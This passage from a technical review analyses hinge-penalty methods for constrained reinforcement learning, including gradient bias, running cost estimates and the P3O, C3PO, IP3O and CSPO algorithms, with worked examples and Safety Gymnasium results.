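Suppose the algorithm samples one episode and uses it both to decide whether the penalty applies and to estimate ∇J_C. With probability 0.8 the agent chooses B. The episode costs nothing and the algorithm applies no penalty. With probability 0.2 the agent chooses A. The episode costs 1, which is more than 0.3, so the algorithm applies the penalty. Its estimate of ∇J_C is the cost times the derivative of log p, or 1/0.2 = 5. The average penalty gradient is therefore

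0.2 × κ × 5 = κ.

This would be the gradient if the policy were over the budget. The estimate of ∇J_C uses exactly the episodes that turn the penalty on, so zeros from the other episodes are not averaged in.

Using one episode for both purposes gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a different objective, in which an episode incurs a penalty of κ times its total cost whenever that cost exceeds d. Jiang and colleagues use this as their main penalty, and in this example it leads to p = 0 for every κ above 1.

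If the algorithm samples a separate episode to decide whether the penalty applies, the two estimates are independent. The separate episode exceeds the budget with probability 0.2, so the average penalty gradient is 0.2κ. With 100 separate episodes, the algorithm applies the penalty only if the agent chose A in more than 30 of them. This happens with probability about 0.006, so the average penalty gradient is about 0.006κ.

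The last two columns of the table show the value of p at which training settles. This is where the reward gradient and the average penalty gradient cancel, or p = 0 if they never do.

| Source of the estimate of J_C | Average penalty gradient at p = 0.2 | Final p, κ = 2 | Final p, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The episode that also supplies the gradient | κ | 0 | 0 |
| One separate episode | 0.2κ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
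| 100 separate episodes | 0.006κ | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Exact value | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Independence alone is therefore not enough. With one separate episode, the average penalty gradient is κp, and training settles at p = 1/κ for every budget from 0 up to 1. With 100 episodes, the result is close to correct at κ = 2 but too cautious at κ = 10, because even rare false alarms then have a large effect.

Yang, Zhang and Fang (2022), in *Stochastic Compositional Optimization with Compositional Constraints*, describe the general problem. When an objective applies a nonlinear function to an expectation, an unbiased gradient requires the slope of that function at the true expectation. Evaluating the slope at a sample instead gives a biased gradient. (The value of the hinge is biased as well, and always upwards: at p = 0.2, the average of max(0, C − 0.3) over single episodes is 0.14, although the true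 penalty is zero.)

The algorithm needs more episodes as the policy approaches the budget. At p = 0.29, it would need about 13,000 separate episodes, rather than 100, to reduce the false-alarm probability to 0.006. But a false alarm matters less there because the policy is already within 0.01 of the optimum.

Ganesh and Aggarwal reduce the bias for smoother objectives, whose slopes change at a limited rate. For these objectives, the bias is of order 1/√B for a batch of B episodes. An algorithm that uses plain averages needs order ε^−4 samples to come within ε of the best policy, and they reduce this to order ε^−2 with multi-level Monte Carlo. This method draws a level q with probability 2^−q and samples 2^q episodes. It then takes the slope estimated from one episode and adds 2^q times the difference between the slope estimated from all the episodes and the slope estimated from the first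 half. On average, the result equals the estimate from the largest batch allowed, but most draws use only a few episodes.

The hinge breaks their assumption because its slope jumps by κ at the budget. When J_C is at the budget, the cost estimates from a large batch and from its first half fall on opposite sides of the budget about a quarter of the time, however large the batch is. The two slopes then differ by κ, and the correction has magnitude 2^q κ. With κ = 2 and 1,024 episodes, this magnitude is 2,048, while the weight being corrected is at most 2.

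### A running estimate of expected cost

Reusing earlier measurements reduces the number of new episodes needed at each step. Suppose the algorithm samples one episode per step and keeps a running average u of the episode costs, giving the newest episode a weight of 0.02. If the policy stays at p = 0.2, u is about as precise as an average over 99 episodes. But if p rises by 0.001 per step, u lags behind the expected cost by about 0.05, so a policy with an expected cost of 0.34 appears to be within the budget.

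Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, correct for this lag in a method for hinge penalties. For a single constraint, their update is

u ← (1 − a)(u + Ĵ_new − Ĵ_old) + aĴ_new,

where a is a small weight. Both Ĵ_new and Ĵ_old come from the current batch, but the first estimates the constraint at the current parameters and the second at the previous ones. The update shifts the old estimate by the measured change, and then mixes in a little of the new measurement. If u was correct on average before the parameters moved, it is correct on average afterwards.

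The algorithm uses the value of u from before the current batch to decide whether the penalty applies. The decision therefore doesn't depend on the batch that supplies the gradient, so the algorithm doesn't need a second batch.

Yang and colleagues say that estimating the constraint from the current mini-batch alone gives no convergence guarantee. In the running example, with one separate episode per step and κ = 2, training settles around p = 0.5, where expected cost is 0.2 over the budget. Smaller steps reduce the noise around 0.5 but don't move the policy towards 0.3, because the gradient is wrong on average. By contrast, the error in u tends to zero as training continues, provided that a shrinks and the step size shrinks faster than √a. Then u averages over more and more samples, and the policy changes slowly enough for u to track it.

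Yang and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds a nearly ε-KKT point after order ε^−6 iterations. The KKT conditions, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, are the usual local conditions for a constrained optimum. They require that the constraint holds, that a multiplier balances the two gradients, and that the multiplier is zero if the constraint is slack. "Nearly" means that the result is within order ε of a point that meets these conditions to within ε. The proof uses this definition because of the kink. With κ = 2, the slope of P_κ is 1 at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.299, so a small gradient can't serve as a sign that the optimum is close.

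The penalty weight can stay constant, but it must be larger than (L + ε)/δ, where L is an upper bound on the slope of the objective and δ is a lower bound on the slope of the constraint wherever the constraint is violated. When training adjusts p directly, L and δ are both 1, so the weight must exceed 1 + ε, which is almost exactly the λ* of the exact penalty theorem.

Most policies are parameterised differently, and a positive δ may not exist for them. A softmax policy, which turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities, would set p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) in the running example. The slope of J_C with respect to θ is then p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 1. A policy that almost always chooses A is far over the budget, but the gradient of J_C is close to zero there, so no positive δ exists and training can stall. Yang and colleagues suggest starting within the constraint and taking steps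 small enough to keep any violation below a fixed size. If p never exceeds 0.5, then δ is 0.21, L is 0.25, and a weight of 1.2 is enough for small ε.

These results are for general stochastic optimisation, and the experiments are on fair classification and continual learning. Applying the method to reinforcement learning takes some care because the episodes depend on the policy. The algorithm would have to reweight episodes from the current policy to compute Ĵ_old. If p has just risen from 0.20 to 0.21, an episode with A should count 0.20/0.21 times as much towards Ĵ_old as towards Ĵ_new. This works while successive policies are similar, but the ratios multiply over long episodes, which can make the estimates very noisy.

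### One batch for all the estimates

The algorithm has to estimate three quantities, J_C, ∇J_C and ∇J_R, but it can use the same episodes for all of them. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* recommends computing the pseudo-reward and the action values from the same episodes because this needs no extra data. Barakat and colleagues instead estimate the occupancy measure first and then sample a batch of episodes for the gradient. Ganesh and Aggarwal also use separate batches.

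Using the same batch for the switch and the gradient is harmful when the batch is a single episode, but the harm fades quickly as the batch grows. At p = 0.2, sharing 100 episodes gives an average penalty gradient of about 0.01κ, compared with 0.006κ when the switch has 100 episodes of its own. But the separate batch doubles the number of episodes. With 200 episodes in total, splitting them in half gives 0.006κ, while using all 200 for both purposes gives about 0.0004κ. Sharing does better here because the switch becomes much more accurate as its batch grows.

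Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, prove a convergence result for a shared batch. Their agent has no reward and tries to visit states and actions as evenly as possible, with evenness measured by the entropy of the occupancy measure. The constraint can be any smooth convex function of the occupancy measure, including a limit on expected cumulative cost. The penalty is a squared hinge with weight β.

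At each iteration, the algorithm samples a batch of episodes and estimates the occupancy measure from it. It differentiates the objective and the penalty at that estimate to obtain the pseudo-rewards, then applies the ordinary policy-gradient formula to the same episodes. Wolf and colleagues call the resulting estimator "dependent and biased". They prove bounds on its variance and on the bias that comes from estimating the occupancy measure and from cutting episodes short.

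Their guarantee needs four assumptions:

- The policy is a softmax whose inputs are smooth functions of the parameters, with bounded first and second derivatives.
- Near every policy, the parameters and the occupancy measure determine each other, and a small change in the occupancy measure requires only a proportionately small change in the parameters. Small moves from the current occupancy measure towards the optimal one must also stay within reach.
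- The objective and the constraint are smooth functions of the occupancy measure. Entropy itself fails this near zero, so an appendix replaces it with a slightly smoothed version.
- Strong duality holds.

The second assumption deals with the flat regions of the softmax. In the running example, θ must change by about 1/(p(1 − p)) for each unit change in p, and this ratio grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. Wolf and colleagues verify the assumption for a softmax with separate, bounded parameters for each state. With wide enough bounds, this family can approximate any stationary policy as closely as the designer likes.

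Under these assumptions, the final policy is within ε of the best entropy, and its expected violation is at most ε. Unlike Zahavy and colleagues' game, the algorithm doesn't need to average over earlier policies. It needs order ε^−2 iterations with order ε^−4 episodes each, or order ε^−6 episodes in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. Apart from constants, this is a million episodes for ε = 0.1 and a trillion for ε = 0.01. Wolf and colleagues consider the batch size conservative and expect that better analysis or variance reduction could lower it.

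The proof works because the penalty is a squared hinge, which is also why the batches are so large. Above the budget, the squared hinge has slope 2β(J_C − d), so a small error in J_C causes only a small error in the weight on cost, whereas the same error could switch the plain hinge's weight from 0 to κ. But in the running example the squared hinge overshoots the budget by 1/(2β), so β must be of order 1/ε to keep the violation below ε, as it is in the theorem. An error of e in J_C then causes an error of order e/ε in the weight, and keeping that below ε requires e to be of order ε². Sampling error shrinks as 1/√B for a batch of B episodes, so B must be of order ε^−4.

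J_R is linear in the occupancy measure and would satisfy the smoothness assumption, but Wolf and colleagues state their theorem only for entropy. In an appendix on deterministic optimisation, where the algorithm doesn't have to estimate J_C from samples, they recommend the plain hinge for problems with non-smooth constraints.

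## Experiments with hinge penalties on expected cost

P3O (Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization) brought the exact penalty into deep reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier work that took this approach to constrained policy optimisation. Algorithms published in 2025 and 2026 modify P3O's hinge and use P3O as a baseline.

### The P3O loss

P3O adds a hinge to PPO. In each round, it collects episodes with the current policy π_k and takes several gradient steps towards a new policy π, reusing the same episodes. To correct for the change of policy, it weights each sampled action by

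ratio = π(a | s) / π_k(a | s).

The function clip(ratio) keeps this number between 0.8 and 1.2. P3O then minimises

loss = L_R + κ max(0, L_C), where

L_R = −E[ min(ratio · A_R, clip(ratio) · A_R) ],
L_C = E[ max(ratio · A_C, clip(ratio) · A_C) ] + (1 − γ)(J_C(π_k) − d).

The averages run over states and actions from π_k, and A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages.

L_R is the ordinary PPO loss. Making a rewarding action more likely lowers the loss only until the action's probability has risen by 20%. This limit keeps π close to the policy that produced the data.

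The average in L_C does the same for cost. Making a costly action less likely lowers L_C only until its probability has fallen by 20%, while making it more likely always raises L_C. The last term in L_C is the amount by which the measured cost of π_k exceeds the budget.

For any two policies, J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) equals the average under π of the old policy's cost advantage, divided by 1 − γ. Without clipping, L_C is therefore approximately (1 − γ)(J_C(π) − d). In the same way, L_R is approximately −(1 − γ)(J_R(π) − J_R(π_k)), so

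loss ≈ −(1 − γ)(P_κ(π) − J_R(π_k)).

Since J_R(π_k) is fixed during the round, minimising the loss approximately maximises the exact penalty objective P_κ. The loss takes the average before applying the hinge, whereas SafeRL-Kit's EPO applies a hinge at each state.

In the running example, with κ = 2 and a current policy of p = 0.2, L_C is p − 0.3 for any larger p, so the penalty begins exactly at the budget. With exact averages, the round ends at p = 0.3, whereas PPO without the penalty would continue to 0.36. This calculation leaves out P3O's additional rule that stops a round once the policy has moved too far. If the current policy is p = 0.5, clipping limits the correction, and successive rounds end at 0.4, 0.32 and 0.3. The swings in the previous section came from a penalty that depended only on whether the old policy was over the budget. P3O's loss also includes an estimate of the new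 policy's cost, so the penalty can switch on or off within a round.

The theorem requires a large κ, but a large κ makes the approximation less accurate. The loss uses the states that π_k visited, although the new policy would visit different ones. Zhang and colleagues show that with one constraint, the worst-case error from this mismatch grows in proportion to κ√δ, where δ measures how far the policy has moved. They offer two ways to choose κ. One is to raise it gradually to a maximum. The other, which they use with κ = 20, is to rescale the advantages to roughly zero mean and unit variance.

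Rescaling the advantages changes the effective weight on cost. If σ_R and σ_C are the standard deviations of the reward and cost advantages, the gradient now combines ∇J_R/σ_R with κ∇J_C/σ_C. In the original units, the weight on cost is κσ_R/σ_C. With κ = 20, this is 10 if σ_C is twice σ_R. The weight also changes as the policy changes. An exact penalty still works as long as the weight stays above λ*, but a fixed multiplier would give a different tradeoff between reward and cost in every round.

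### What the P3O theorem assumes

According to Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions whenever κ is at least the largest multiplier. In fact, κ must exceed the largest multiplier, as the tie at κ = 1 in the running example showed. In their proof, Zhang and colleagues try to rule out an infeasible optimum by showing that a feasible policy scores at least as well, but this is a contradiction only if the feasible policy scores strictly better.

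The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum minimises the Lagrangian of the loss, which is the same as maximising L in this report's notation. This assumption is based on the KKT conditions, which are only local. They are enough for a convex problem but may not be for a neural network.

To see how this can fail, suppose the running example has another action that costs 1 and earns nothing. A network with a single parameter x between 0 and 1 chooses A with probability x², the useless action with probability x − x², and B otherwise, so J_C = x and J_R = x². With a budget of 0.3, the best feasible choice is x = 0.3, which earns a reward of 0.09. The KKT multiplier there is 0.6, the slope of x² at 0.3. At κ = 0.7, which is above the multiplier, x = 1 still scores 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, more than 0.09. The penalty enforces the budget only when κ exceeds 1.3.

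A weight of 0.7 makes x = 0.3 a local optimum, so gradient ascent that starts within the budget would stop there. A run that starts close to x = 1 would stay over the budget. P3O can start from any policy, which Zhang and colleagues rightly present as an advantage, because log-barrier methods need a feasible start. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network will end up within the budget from every starting point.

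### How P3O performed

The main comparison covers two simulated tasks. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for moving along a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a narrow safe region. In PointGather, a simple agent earns reward for collecting apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it hits. Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps with each of five random seeds. The table gives means and 95% confidence intervals. Like PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS adjusts a multiplier during training, but it first solves for an improved policy and then fits the network to it.

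| Algorithm | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.9 ± 11.7 | 46.2 ± 7.5 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.5 ± 26.3 | 57.7 ± 9.4 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.8 ± 52.1 | 27.7 ± 7.3 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.1 ± 19.9 | 34.5 ± 11.2 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

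P3O had the highest mean reward on both tasks. On AntCircle its interval overlaps that of FOCOPS, and part of its lead may come from using more of the budget. PPO-Lagrangian left nearly half the budget unused. On PointGather, P3O earned 46% more than FOCOPS at the same average cost, so the gap there must have another cause. P3O's average cost on PointGather was slightly over the limit, although the difference is well within the uncertainty. (The percentage gains in the paper's text are smaller than those in the table because they divide by P3O's own score.)

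PointGather's reward already includes a fixed-multiplier penalty, since the agent loses one point for every bomb it collects. All four algorithms, and the unconstrained PPO that Zhang and colleagues ran for reference, therefore trained with λ = 1 built into the reward. Zhang and colleagues report that the deduction somewhat discouraged PPO from collecting bombs, but PPO still exceeded the limit. This shows only that a multiplier of 1 was too small for this task.

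"Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning" also tests P3O with two cost limits, on a navigation task with hazards and pillars. Using a hinge penalty on only one cost left the other over its limit, while using a separate hinge for each brought both within their limits. On Safety Gym's PointGoal task, CPO earned a high reward but exceeded the cost limit, which the paper attributes to CPO's linear approximation of the constraint.

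The estimate of J_C(π_k) came from few episodes, since each round collected only enough steps for 30 full episodes in both tasks in the table. If the number of bombs in an episode followed a Poisson distribution with mean 0.5, an average over 30 episodes would have a standard error of about 0.13, or a quarter of the limit. P3O still stayed close to the limit on average, so an imprecise switch did not prevent a good result here.

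### Discounted and undiscounted cost

Zhang and colleagues define J_C as a discounted cost, with γ = 0.99 in the experiments, but they do not state whether the costs in the table are discounted. The hinge and the table appear to use the same measure, because P3O ended near the stated limits on both tasks. An AntCircle episode has 1,000 steps, and an agent that is unsafe at 46 of them, spread evenly, has a discounted cost of only about 4.6. If the hinge had used discounted cost and the table undiscounted cost, the penalty would have stayed off until about 500 steps per episode were unsafe. PointGather episodes have 100 steps, and the same mismatch would have let the costs in the table rise to about 0.79.

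Both most likely use undiscounted episode totals, since a limit of 50 unsafe steps is easier to interpret than a limit on a discounted sum. If so, L_C adds the measured undiscounted excess to cost advantages that, with γ = 0.99, estimate the change in discounted cost. When costs are spread evenly on AntCircle, removing 10 unsafe steps lowers discounted cost by only about 1. A policy 10 steps over the limit would therefore have to remove about 100 unsafe steps before L_C reached zero.

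In that case the penalty would rarely switch off within a round. The old policy's measured cost would determine once per round whether the penalty applied, and only clipping and the stopping rule would prevent large overcorrections. P3O would then behave less like the calculation above, which ended exactly at p = 0.3.

### Moving the hinge inside the budget

Milosevic and colleagues think that a network that reaches the edge of the budget too early is more likely to get stuck in a local optimum with low reward. P3O does not penalize a policy for using all its remaining budget, b = d − J_C(π_k), in a single update. Their algorithm, C3PO, starts the hinge penalty once the estimated cost has risen by a fraction f of b. The penalty is the same as P3O's if π_k is already over the budget or if f = 1.

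Suppose the policy in the running example starts at p = 0.1, with slack 0.2, and f = 0.05. The first round can raise p by at most 0.01. The slack then shrinks by 5% each round, and after 59 rounds p is within 0.01 of the budget of 0.3. In this example the policy approaches the budget without crossing it, so C3PO is slower but keeps the same optimum.

The experiments compared the algorithms on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using 10 million training steps and five seeds. C3PO used f = 0.05 and a weight of 30, while P3O used the settings recommended in its paper. Each cell gives mean reward, then mean cost.

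| Task | P3O | C3PO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,122; 21.2 | 3,043; 15.0 | 3,210; 28.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,020; 27.0 | 2,458; 13.3 | 3,033; 23.2 |
| Humanoid | 5,492; 4.2 | 5,389; 1.2 | 5,814; 12.7 |
| Hopper | 1,633; 14.6 | 1,674; 9.9 | 240; 38.8 |
| CarButton | 0.2; 40.9 | 2.3; 53.4 | 0.3; 39.2 |
| PointGoal | 5.7; 17.1 | 23.8; 37.9 | 9.4; 22.5 |
| RacecarCircle | 0.9; 13.1 | 25.9; 5.0 | 30.9; 31.7 |
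| PointPush | 0.7; 14.1 | 4.5; 20.2 | 0.6; 18.2 |

The table only partly supports Milosevic and colleagues' claim that C3PO consistently gets more reward than earlier PPO-style penalty methods and keeps more strictly to the constraints. P3O got more reward than C3PO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, though it exceeded the limit on HalfCheetah. C3PO and P3O each met the limit on six of the eight tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on four. C3PO far exceeded the limit on CarButton and PointGoal.

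RacecarCircle is C3PO's clearest success. P3O earned a reward of 0.9 at a cost of 13.1, and C3PO earned 25.9 at a cost of 5.0. Both average costs are well below 25, where the hinge is zero and P_κ is just the reward. C3PO's result is therefore far better even under P3O's own objective, so P3O failed to optimise that objective. A noisy estimate of J_C could have triggered the penalty when the true expected cost was below 25. P3O could also have converged to a local optimum of the kind Milosevic and colleagues describe. The reported results don't distinguish between these explanations.

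### Smoothing the hinge

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that P3O penalises the policy only after it has broken the limit. They argue that the sudden change in gradient makes training unstable near the budget and lowers the final reward. Their algorithm, IP3O, replaces the hinge with a smooth function called CELU:

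CELU(x) = x when x ≥ 0, and α(exp(x/α) − 1) when x < 0.

Here x is the estimated excess over the budget. Above the budget, CELU equals the hinge. Below it, CELU is negative, so the policy receives a bonus for reducing its cost further. The bonus levels off at α times the weight, because an unlimited bonus could teach the agent to stay safe and ignore its task.

This removes the kink and, with it, the exactness. In the running example the objective below the budget is p − κα(exp((p − 0.3)/α) − 1). Setting its derivative to zero gives

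p = 0.3 − α ln κ

as long as this is not negative. With α = 0.1, the optimum is about 0.23 at κ = 2 and 0.07 at κ = 10. A plain hinge gives 0.3 at both weights. Like a fixed multiplier, CELU penalises cost that the budget allows, although the penalty fades as the policy moves further below the budget.

Hazra and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that IP3O has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever κ is at least the largest multiplier. Their proof requires κ CELU(x) ≥ λ*x for negative x, which is false close to the budget. At κ = 2, λ* = 1, α = 0.1 and x = −0.05, the left side is about −0.079 and the right side is −0.05. In a later appendix, they contradict the theorem by acknowledging that the penalty limits the best achievable reward, because the policy keeps reducing cost after it has met the limit.

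In general, the optimum leaves α ln(κ/λ*) of the budget unused, so the size of the effect depends on α. Hazra and colleagues use a weight of 20, but their loss, as written, divides the cost advantages, but not the reward advantages, by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the weight in terms of J_R and J_C is therefore 2,000. If λ* were 1, the unused budget would be about 0.8 at α = 0.1, 3.8 at α = 0.5 and 7.6 at α = 1, out of a limit of 25. Leaving this much unused may be acceptable for the sake of a safety margin, and the designer could get a similar margin with an exact penalty by lowering d.

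The experiments fit this calculation. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, α = 0.1 gave more reward than α = 0.5 but led to frequent violations. Hazra and colleagues report that on the velocity-limited robots, with α = 0.5, IP3O stayed within the limit and got more reward than P3O. On the Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks, with α = 0.1, it often exceeded the limit but got much more reward on the Goal tasks. On a third set of tasks, with α = 1, it stayed within the limits best overall and lost a little reward. The results are shown as curves, without a table of rewards and costs, so the size of IP3O's advantage over P3O is hard to judge.

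### A squared hinge scaled by its gradient

CSPO, from Belouadah and colleagues, combines an adjusted multiplier with a squared hinge. They criticise P3O for depending on large penalty weights, which can amplify errors in the estimated gradient. The bound in the P3O paper and the false alarms discussed in the previous section support this concern. Belouadah and colleagues also object that existing methods apply the same correction whether expected cost responds strongly or weakly to the policy's parameters.

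Their correction divides the squared hinge by the squared length of the cost gradient, so that, to first order, one full step on this term alone removes a chosen fraction of the excess. The softmax policy p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) from the previous section shows why this can help. At p = 0.9 the excess is 0.6, but the slope of J_C with respect to θ is only 0.09, so an ordinary squared hinge gives a gradient of 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.054. With a fraction of 0.3, the scaled version moves θ by 0.3 × 0.6/0.09 = 2, which takes p from 0.9 to about 0.55. This is lower than the linear estimate of 0.72 because the slope increases along the way. In practice CSPO takes much smaller steps, and it limits and smooths the scaling factor to handle noisy gradients.

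The CSPO experiments used nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. CSPO's cost, averaged over the middle half of the results from the last 100 epochs, was within the limit on all nine tasks. On Hopper, it earned a reward of 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, while P3O earned 1,255 at a cost of 24.4. On HalfCheetah, however, CSPO earned 2,008, less than FOCOPS, which earned 2,871 and also met the limit.

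The comparison with PPO-Lagrangian is more informative because CSPO becomes PPO-Lagrangian when the chosen fraction is zero. The two also used the same starting value and learning rate for the multiplier. After a violation, CSPO returned to the budget sooner on average in all nine tasks. It took 3.1 epochs on PointGoal and 5.2 on Ant, compared with 7.1 and 14.0 for PPO-Lagrangian. But it did not exceed the budget less often in every task. On PointButton it averaged 104 violations, compared with 83 for PPO-Lagrangian. These results are good evidence that a penalty that responds immediately to the excess shortens violations. They aren't evidence for an exact penalty, because the multiplier still has to reach λ*.

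The two papers also report very different results for the same baseline. On PointGoal, with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 9.4 in Milosevic and colleagues' experiments and 21.8 in Belouadah and colleagues', at almost the same cost. On HalfCheetah, Milosevic and colleagues reported the higher reward, 3,033 compared with 1,841. The papers summarise their runs differently, and their settings may differ too. When results for one algorithm vary this much between papers, it is risky to attribute a similar gap between two algorithms to the shape of the penalty.

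### A squared hinge with an entropy objective

Wolf and colleagues also tested their method. It uses a squared hinge and its objective is entropy, so the results don't concern the plain hinge or the problem of maximising J_R.

The experiments examine whether the last policy is usable. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered an average over the whole run, in which slack in some rounds can offset violations in others. The paper reports that on a grid world, its method was robust to the choice of penalty weight and to gradient noise. It also reports that on two continuous-control tasks, which its theory does not cover, policies from late in training stayed stably within the constraint.

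These results support penalties as a way to obtain one usable policy. They do not test exactness, which a squared hinge generally lacks.

### The missing controlled comparison

An experimenter could test the difference between a fixed-multiplier penalty and an exact penalty by removing only the max from P3O's loss and keeping the weight, network, clipping and data collection the same. Without the max, the loss reduces to L_R + κL_C, because the measured excess J_C(π_k) − d does not depend on the new policy and drops out of the gradient. The resulting algorithm is PPO on the reward r − κc, with separate critics for reward and cost.

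None of the papers on P3O, C3PO, IP3O and CSPO reports this comparison. They compare hinge penalties mainly with adjusted multipliers and trust-region methods, which differ from P3O in several ways. In the P3O experiments, for example, PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier started at 1, while P3O's weight was 20. PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier also changes gradually and can stay high after the policy has returned to the budget. If P3O does better, the cause could be its larger initial weight, its faster response or the absence of a penalty below the budget.

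Zhang and colleagues ran one indirectly relevant experiment, in which they trained P3O on AntCircle with several cost limits. They report that its cost converged close to each limit. A fixed multiplier would need retuning for each limit to do this, because the limit d does not appear in its training signal. The experiment does not distinguish the hinge from an adjusted multiplier, which also responds to d.

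A direct comparison would need two fixed-multiplier agents. The first would use the same weight as the hinge, to show the effect of removing the max. With a weight as large as 20, it would probably leave most of the budget unused, just as a fixed multiplier of 2 gives p = 0 in the running example. The second would use a λ tuned to meet the original limit, because the first alone would be an unfair test of fixed multipliers. The experimenter would then change the limit without retuning κ or λ and measure expected cost on new episodes. If the theory carries over to neural networks, the hinge agent's expected cost should follow the new limit as long as the limit binds and κ remains large enough, while the tuned agent's expected cost should stay the same.
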